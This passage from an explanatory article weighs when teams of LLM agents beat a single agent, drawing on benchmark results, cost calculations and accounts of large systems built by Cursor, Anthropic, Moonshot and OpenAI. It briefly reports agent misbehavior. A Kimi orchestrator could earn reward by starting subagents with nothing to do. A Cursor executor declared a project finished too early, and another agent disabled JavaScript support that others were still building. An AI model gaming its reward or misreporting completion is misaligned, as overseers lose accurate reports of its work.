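| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

In financial analysis, centralized teams solved 63.1% of tasks, up from 34.9% with a single agent. One worker could study company filings while another read news about regulation and a third assessed the effects on operations. The single agent did the same searches one after another and did not get far enough in any of them. In Minecraft, as in the stone wall example, the workers could do little of the work separately.

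Kim and colleagues conclude that the contrast depends on whether the task can be divided. Difficulty does not explain it, because financial analysis (0.407) and Minecraft (0.419) have almost the same complexity score on their scale from 0 to 1. The score is a poor guide in any case, because one of its three components is how much teams lost on the benchmark, which is what it would have to predict.

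They also report that teams do worse on tasks with many tools. This result is less secure, because it disappears when the analysis accounts for results from the same benchmark being related. Decentralized teams still gained a little on office work, which had the most tools (16).

The loss is small in software repair, but it can be much larger when two coding agents share one job. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them divide the work.

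### The 45 percent threshold

The single agent's own score offers a simple way to guess whether a team will help. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*s*,

where *s* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at *s* = 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45%. Below this threshold, the equation predicts that more agents will help, and above it that they will do harm. A high score leaves less room for improvement, while the cost of coordination remains.

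The 45% threshold is uncertain. The average single-agent score was 46.6%, so a threshold above the average should be slightly higher than 45%. More importantly, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

Kim and colleagues checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from software repair and command-line tasks. It was right in 15 of them (94%). The published scores reproduce this result if the single agent is compared with the best of the four kinds of team. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four, the rule is right in 13 cases.

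Taking the best of four teams favours the teams, because one may score well by luck, especially with only 20 tasks per test. The rule's nine correct predictions below the threshold are therefore less impressive. The rule was also right in six of the seven cases at or above the threshold, where a lucky team would count against it. But chance can help the rule there too, because a single agent that happens to score well on 20 tasks is hard to beat.

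Kim and colleagues call the single agent's score the most robust predictor of whether a team will help. Their 260 results come from only six benchmarks, though, and results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. When they allowed for this, the single agent's score still significantly predicted success (*p* = 0.004), but that means only that all arrangements do better on tasks where one agent does well. The threshold depends on a different term, which combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, and that term was no longer significant (*p* = 0.105).

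The link between errors in the execution traces and lower scores where a single agent does well did hold up (*p* = 0.030). Every kind of team had more of these errors than the single agent, which is some indirect evidence that teams do worse in those cases.

The 45% threshold has exceptions in both directions, which fits the journal version's description of it as a practical rule. A single agent solved 62.9% of the office tasks, and decentralized teams still did better. On the command-line tasks, a single agent solved only 34.4%, yet three of the four kinds of team did worse. The equation also predicts scores poorly on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit it. A user can reasonably try a team when a single agent scores below 45%, and require evidence that a team would help before using one when the score is higher.

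### A stronger model or a larger team?

The threshold applies to a particular model on a particular task, so a better model can remove the need for a team. The scores from Kim and colleagues allow a rough comparison between adding agents and strengthening each one. "Best team" is the highest score among the four kinds of team.

| Model | Software repair, alone | Software repair, best team | Command line, alone | Command line, best team |
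|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5% | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 40% | 20% or less | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 45% | 20% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 60% | 45% | 30% |

In software repair, a single agent using the next stronger model in the family always beat a team using the weaker one. A single GPT-5 mini solved 40% of the tasks, while the best team of GPT-5 nano agents solved 35%. The advantage of a stronger model was less clear on command-line tasks, where GPT-5 alone did no better than GPT-5 mini but gained 20 points from working in a team. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so differences of 5 or 10 points mean little, and the comparison does not hold cost constant.

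Sander and colleagues likewise found that replacing the model had a far larger effect than adding agents. But Yadav and colleagues found that a stronger model does not always work better with other agents, so a user who needs a team should test the model in that team before paying more.

### Strong orchestrators and cheap workers

A team can also mix strong and weak models. Suppose the orchestrator uses 20% of the tokens, and the strong model costs ten times as much per token as the weak one. If an all-strong team costs $10, a strong orchestrator with weak workers costs $2.80, and a weak orchestrator with strong workers costs $8.20.

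Kim and colleagues tried both on 100 web research tasks.

| Models (strong and weak) | All strong | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 43% | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 37% | 18% | 23% |

Strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator in all three model families, although the differences were only 2 to 5 tasks out of 100. No mixed team in the table beat the all-strong one. For the Claude models, however, a chart in the same paper gives the all-strong team 32% instead of the table's 43%. If the chart is right, the team with a weak orchestrator would have done better.

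Mixing stronger and weaker models did less harm in decentralized teams, where agents debate as equals. Across six mixtures, these teams scored an average of 2 points higher than teams using only the stronger model. Two GPT-5 agents and one GPT-5 nano solved 56% of the tasks, compared with 50% for three GPT-5 agents. Kim and colleagues attribute most of these gains to the stronger model in each mixture.

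The cheaper design can still be worthwhile if the workers' parts are easy. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), one developer's test of building a web application, paired a strong planner with a cheaper model that wrote the code. Claude Opus 4.7 working alone scored 97 out of 100 in 18 minutes for about $4. That score left almost no room for better quality, so a pair could justify its added complexity only by being faster or cheaper.

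### When extra agents are worth paying for

Some work does not fit into one context window. Thirty annual reports of 100,000 tokens each come to 3 million tokens, 15 times the capacity of a 200,000-token window. Several agents can split the reports, but a single agent can also handle them by writing down its findings after each one and clearing its context before the next. The team's advantage in this case is that its members can read at the same time.

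Wide searches benefit for a similar reason. An agent that follows one promising lead may never get to the others, while several agents can follow different leads from the start. *Multi-Agent Systems Scale Research via Parallel Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's account of its research system, reports that a strong lead agent with cheaper workers did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal test. It also attributes most of the variation in performance to token use. The result supports using teams for this kind of search, but the comparison was not made at equal cost. The summary warns against starting too many agents, such as 50 for a simple question.

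When there is a deadline, adding agents can be worth the extra money. If one agent takes five hours and costs $20, and a team takes one hour and costs $35, the team is worth it to anyone who would pay $15 to save four hours. Having a single agent reason for longer can't save those hours, because it makes the task take more time.

Checking is another good use for a second agent. Kim and colleagues found that single agents left out information they needed in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralized teams. The rate of contradictions was 12% to 19% for single agents and 9% for centralized teams. A reviewer that starts with an empty history may notice something the original agent has stopped questioning, and one reviewer may be enough.

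Different agents can also solve different problems. Tran and Kiela compared how a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and a sequential team answered 1,175 questions. The single agent was right on 389 and the team on 337, but at least one of them was right on 461. A judge that always chose the correct answer when either system gave it could therefore have raised the score from 33% to 39%. An ordinary judge would capture only part of that gain, and running both systems would cost more than running one.

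Making many attempts is much more useful when automatic tests can check them. Suppose an agent repairs a program correctly 20% of the time. At least one of ten independent attempts will then succeed 89% of the time, and a reliable set of tests can identify it. Voting would be much less useful, because most of the votes would be for faulty repairs.

### Two worked decisions

Some tasks divide easily, such as making a table of revenue growth for thirty companies, each with a 100,000-token report. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million tokens read, one pass through the reports costs $12, whether one agent reads them or ten. If each report takes ten minutes, one agent needs five hours. Ten workers with three reports each need 30 minutes, plus perhaps 10 minutes for an orchestrator to brief them and merge the results. The orchestrator reads thirty 500-token findings, which adds 6 cents.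 Adding workers is better here because the team finishes much sooner for almost the same price.

If each figure has a 95% chance of being right, all thirty will be right only 21% of the time. The user could spend another $12 on a second agent that checks every report, or on a model that costs twice as much and gets 98% of the figures right. The better model raises the chance of a perfect table to 55%. A checker that catches 80% of the errors raises it to 74%, but one that catches 40% of them raises it to only 40%. Testing both options on a few reports with known figures would show which is the better purchase.

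Closing a company's monthly accounts is a sequential task. Suppose it takes twelve steps, each using the previous result. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the job correctly 69% of the time, well above the 45% threshold. Dividing the steps among three agents adds two handovers. If each handover has a 95% chance of passing on everything the next agent needs, the success rate falls to 63%, and the work gets no faster.

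The user could instead run the whole job three times and accept a result that at least two runs agree on. If the runs' errors were independent, the accepted result would be right 78% of the time, at three times the cost. A model that costs three times as much would match that if it got 98% of the steps right, and at 99% it would complete the job correctly 89% of the time. The stronger model is the better choice if it reaches that level, especially since three runs of the same model would probably share some errors. If each step in the accounts can be tested, for example by checking that debits equal credits, a single agent can repeat only the steps that fail, which may be cheaper than either option.

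## How do working systems run hundreds or thousands of agents?

Most builders of large agent systems divide the work so that few agents need to talk to each other. Workers report to a planner or add to a shared code repository, and software checks as much of the result as it can. Published systems range from a few agents searching the web to about 10,000 working on a mathematical proof. Their builders have rarely compared them with a single agent at the same cost.

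### A lead agent and a few searchers

Anthropic's research feature, described in its *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), is a small star. A lead agent plans the search and starts subagents that search in parallel, and another subagent handles the citations. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* puts the usual number of subagents at three to five and gives the example of finding every board member of the 65 information technology companies in the S&P 500. This task divides easily because each company can be looked up separately.

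A single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, according to Anthropic figures quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025). The multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so its 90.2% advantage on Anthropic's internal test came with much higher token use.

### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

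A team can also work without a lead agent if software prevents collisions. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system Git forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. The agents left notes and progress files instead of sending messages. The next agents needed them because every session started with an empty history.

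Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, since agents given a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke existing code, so he added automatic checks to prevent this.

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

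Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to divide the job among the agents. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault involved the files chosen for the agents' compiler, and further tests could narrow it down. Agents could then fix different files at the same time. Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for faulty pairs.

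The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces are slower than those GCC produces with optimizations turned off. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation". Carlini does not report a single-agent run on the same budget.

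### Cursor's move from equals to planners and workers

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, also began with agents of equal status but had to abandon the design. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents that chose their own tasks and recorded them in one shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents completed only as much work as two or three.

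Gunther's scalability law gives a rough estimate of how much the lock limited output. If waiting for the lock was the only problem and 20 agents produced 2.5 times as much as one, the contention coefficient *a* was about 0.37. No number of agents could then have produced more than about 2.7 times as much as one, so adding more would have gained very little.

Cursor's agents and Carlini's agents both used locks. Cursor's agents all needed the same file, but each of Carlini's locks covered one task, so an agent that found a task taken could start another.

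Cursor next let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, which no agent was responsible for.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. In one, a planner wrote a full plan, an executor assigned the parts to workers, and a judge decided whether the result was good enough. The slowest worker held up each cycle, and the team couldn't easily change a plan that turned out to be wrong. Cursor then removed the judge and gave the planning to the executor, which also had to assign, review and merge work and decide when to stop. The executor sometimes went to sleep, did the workers' jobs itself or declared the project finished too early.

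The final design is a tree. A root planner divides the project and writes no code. It can give parts to subplanners, which can divide them again. Workers never contact each other. Each takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. The report includes the result and any concerns or unexpected findings, so caveats are less likely to be lost in a summary.

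Cursor also removed an "integrator" agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Workers merged their own changes instead.

The team's main project was a web browser. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. Cursor divided them among separate streams of work, each with its own machine, about 300 agents and its own tree. The tree for page styling had 9 planners and 111 tasks in progress after 46 hours. Its display showed 12.9 billion tokens sent to the models and 514 million received, so the agents read about 25 times as much as they wrote.

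Cursor let the agents introduce small errors. When it required every change to be perfect, one typo could stop the whole team, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. After Cursor relaxed the rule, the number of errors stayed roughly constant because other agents soon fixed them. Lin recommends a final clean-up before release.

The browser had over a million lines of code and could display Wikipedia and CNN, but slowly. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, because an agent had disabled JavaScript support while other agents were still building it. Lin does not give the cost, but says that Cursor's long-running experiments together used trillions of tokens.

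### The same models in a better-organized team

In July 2026, Cursor compared its old system with a redesigned one. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They used the same models and had the same time. The agents had no internet access and did not know about the test suite that would grade them. (The models may well have seen SQLite's public source code in training, so the manual was probably not their only source.)

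Depending on the models used, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests after four hours, while the old one passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new system eventually passed all the tests. The difference in organization was clearest with Grok 4.5, where Cursor stopped the old system after just under two hours.

| Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted in about two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
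| Conflicts between changes | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

On the SQLite project, the old system had more than one conflict for every change submitted. In January, Lin had told Willison that with the same design, most changes to the browser caused no conflicts because the planners divided the work so well. SQLite may be harder to divide than a browser, or Grok 4.5 may have divided it badly.

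Among other changes, Cursor now requires planners to settle design decisions themselves and make sure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. Planners record these decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision links to it, and the compiler checks the link. If two planners contradict each other, a separate agent reconciles their documents. Another neutral agent resolves conflicting edits, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own.

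Many of the conflicts had occurred in large files, so workers can now flag such a file, and the system blocks further changes to it until an agent has split it up. Agents also keep a short guide to surprises they have come across, which every new agent reads at the start. One reviewer might see a worker's whole history, while another sees only the finished code. Lin suspects that these reviews contributed a lot, but Cursor introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the comparison which ones mattered.

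The old system sometimes passed the full suite too, but with much more code. With Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed, the old one with 64,305 lines of code and the new one with 9,908.

### What the planners and workers cost

The cost of rebuilding SQLite varied by a factor of eight. The Decoder article *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the totals from Cursor's chart.

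| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

The workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the cheapest one. Judging by The Decoder's own figures, much of this gap seems to come from token use, though the article attributes it almost entirely to the price of the models. Across the whole run, GPT-5.5 used 14.7 billion tokens, 5.7 times the cheapest run's 2.6 billion, while its average cost per token was only 1.4 times as high.

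Fable 5, the more expensive planner, used fewer tokens for planning than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many as Opus 4.8's workers, so the run cost more overall. A cheap planner would not necessarily have saved money either.

These results differ from those of Kim and colleagues, whose mixed teams did worse than teams that used only the stronger model. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues paired GPT-5 with the far weaker GPT-5 nano, while Cursor used Composer 2.5, which The Decoder describes as level with GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. Cursor's workers also had detailed instructions and a compiler to catch many of their mistakes.

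Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "solo", which apparently means one model in both roles, not one agent. Those runs cost $5,153 and $20,057, and Cursor graded them only informally. The experiment is good evidence that organization matters, but it can't show whether a team beats a single agent. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a practitioner's notes on the experiment, adds that Cursor was testing its own product on one task with an unusually good test suite.

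### Training an orchestrator to divide the work

Cursor's planners follow instructions that people wrote and revised. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead trained a model to decide when to start other agents. According to Kimi, the company's own site, the idea came from an employee who gave up at line 100 while writing fixed rules for collecting stock news.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes an orchestrator that learns by trial and error while its subagents stay fixed. If both were learning, it would be unclear whether a wrong answer came from the orchestrator dividing the task badly or a subagent doing its part badly. The orchestrator can start up to 100 subagents, which can make up to 1,500 tool calls in total.

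During training, the orchestrator receives a reward with three parts:

*r* = *λ*₁*r*(parallel) + *λ*₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The last part rewards solving the task. Training with that part alone led to "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator did everything with one agent, so the first part rewards starting subagents. The orchestrator could then earn reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that get finished. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the reward for solving the task.

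The training also limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each stage. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 steps in total. If the orchestrator splits the longest job into two halves of 15 steps, the count falls to 16 and the total stays the same. The limit therefore encourages speed, but it doesn't discourage a high total, since a hundred subagents taking 30 steps each would also count as 31 critical steps.

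On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the team scored 78.4% and a single agent scored 60.6%. Letting the single agent discard its old history raised its score to 74.9%, which closed most of the gap. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many separate facts, the team scored 79.0% and the single agent scored 72.7%. The single agent could not discard its history on this test, and a task that overflowed its context window counted as failed. The team's largest remaining lead, 58.3% to 41.6%, was on Moonshot's own test, which the company designed to reward parallel work.

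On WideSearch, the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. Moonshot did not give them equal token budgets. On BrowseComp, for example, each subagent could take up to 100 steps of its own.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest run with published figures is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the system found a proof of breakdown about 88 hours after the first agents started. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once.

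People at OpenAI mainly decided which agents worked on what. They divided the agents into groups, let agents communicate only within their own group, and gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. About 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.

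The groups exchanged ideas indirectly. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts. This resembles a tree in which managers pass summaries upward. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI does not say how the agents were organized *inside* a group, including whether one of them led the others, how they divided the proof, or who could message whom.

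The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, and 10,000 agents form almost 50 million pairs. If each message had one recipient, at most about 5% of the pairs in the successful group were in direct contact. If many messages went to the whole group, the agents could have read thousands of times as many messages as they sent. OpenAI does not say how many agents received each message.

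The agents also wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 per message. If a message averaged 500 tokens, messages made up about 1% of what they wrote. The number of tokens they read is missing, and we could tell more from it about how much computation communication took.

OpenAI executives put the run's cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). There is no single-agent cost to compare this with, because one agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work if all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours. The run also doesn't show that the problem needed 10,000 agents, since OpenAI did not try smaller groups under the same conditions and switched to a better version of its model partway through.

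Anthropic's search of DNA databases in the same month used about 950 agents over 21 hours, or at most 20,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. A database search is easy to divide in principle, but these totals do not show how Anthropic's agents divided it or what information they exchanged.

### What the systems have in common

The coding systems are the most alike. In both Carlini's team and Cursor's tree, workers never message each other, and they learn about each other's work through a shared repository. Compilers and tests catch many mistakes. Cursor's second system added more shared records and checks, but no direct links between workers.

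The search systems fit only part of this pattern. Kimi's subagents keep separate memories and return their results to the orchestrator, so they have few links but no shared record. There is also no compiler to reject a wrong answer to a web search. OpenAI's run was the largest, but its agents could message others in their group, so it is the weakest evidence that big teams need to restrict communication.

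The most consistent feature of these systems is that their work divides into separate parts. Carlini's 16 agents didn't help with the Linux kernel until he found a way to divide the work. Cursor's agents did badly when two planners built the same thing in different ways. For the Navier–Stokes proof, only the division of work between groups is public, so it's unclear how well the proof itself divided.

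### Why small teams can struggle where large ones succeed

These builders found high overhead, as did the experiments with small teams. Twenty Cursor agents did the work of two or three, a worse result than most of the small teams had. A controlled experiment usually measures one fixed design, but the builders changed theirs until it worked, so the published systems are the ones left after they discarded versions with too much overhead.

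The tasks are also much longer. If briefing a worker and merging its result takes 3,000 tokens, that adds 50% to a 6,000-token job but only 1% to a 300,000-token one. In Kim and colleagues' Minecraft test, one agent could build a stone wall in three turns, so any briefing was a large part of the total. A worker writing one component of a database may run for an hour after a single briefing.

These systems also have a different standard for success. Kim and colleagues tested whether a team does better than one agent with a similar budget, while Cursor tested whether a team could build a database at all, and do it in a few hours. A team can waste most of its tokens and still pass Cursor's test, as Cursor's old system did when it wrote six times as much code as it needed. OpenAI evidently considered finishing in four days worth millions of dollars, whatever the overhead.

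### What the builders don't report

Builders choose which runs to publish, and those that sell agents have a reason to publish the good ones. OpenAI tried its agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in total, 130 billion of them in the successful run on Navier–Stokes. That run therefore cost less than the whole attempt, and a company that ran a similar search and found nothing might never mention it.

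Cursor is unusually open about the designs it abandoned. Its old and new systems had the same models and the same amount of time, but both were teams of agents. Of the systems here, only Anthropic's research feature and Kimi have published single-agent scores to compare with the team's, and in both cases the team could use more tokens. None of the builders has published how one agent performs with the team's whole token budget.

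Runs of this size are also unusual. According to The Decoder, a 64-agent rewrite of the programming tool Bun took 11 days and cost about $165,000. The Decoder also cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of the agents that businesses used took at most ten steps before a person intervened.
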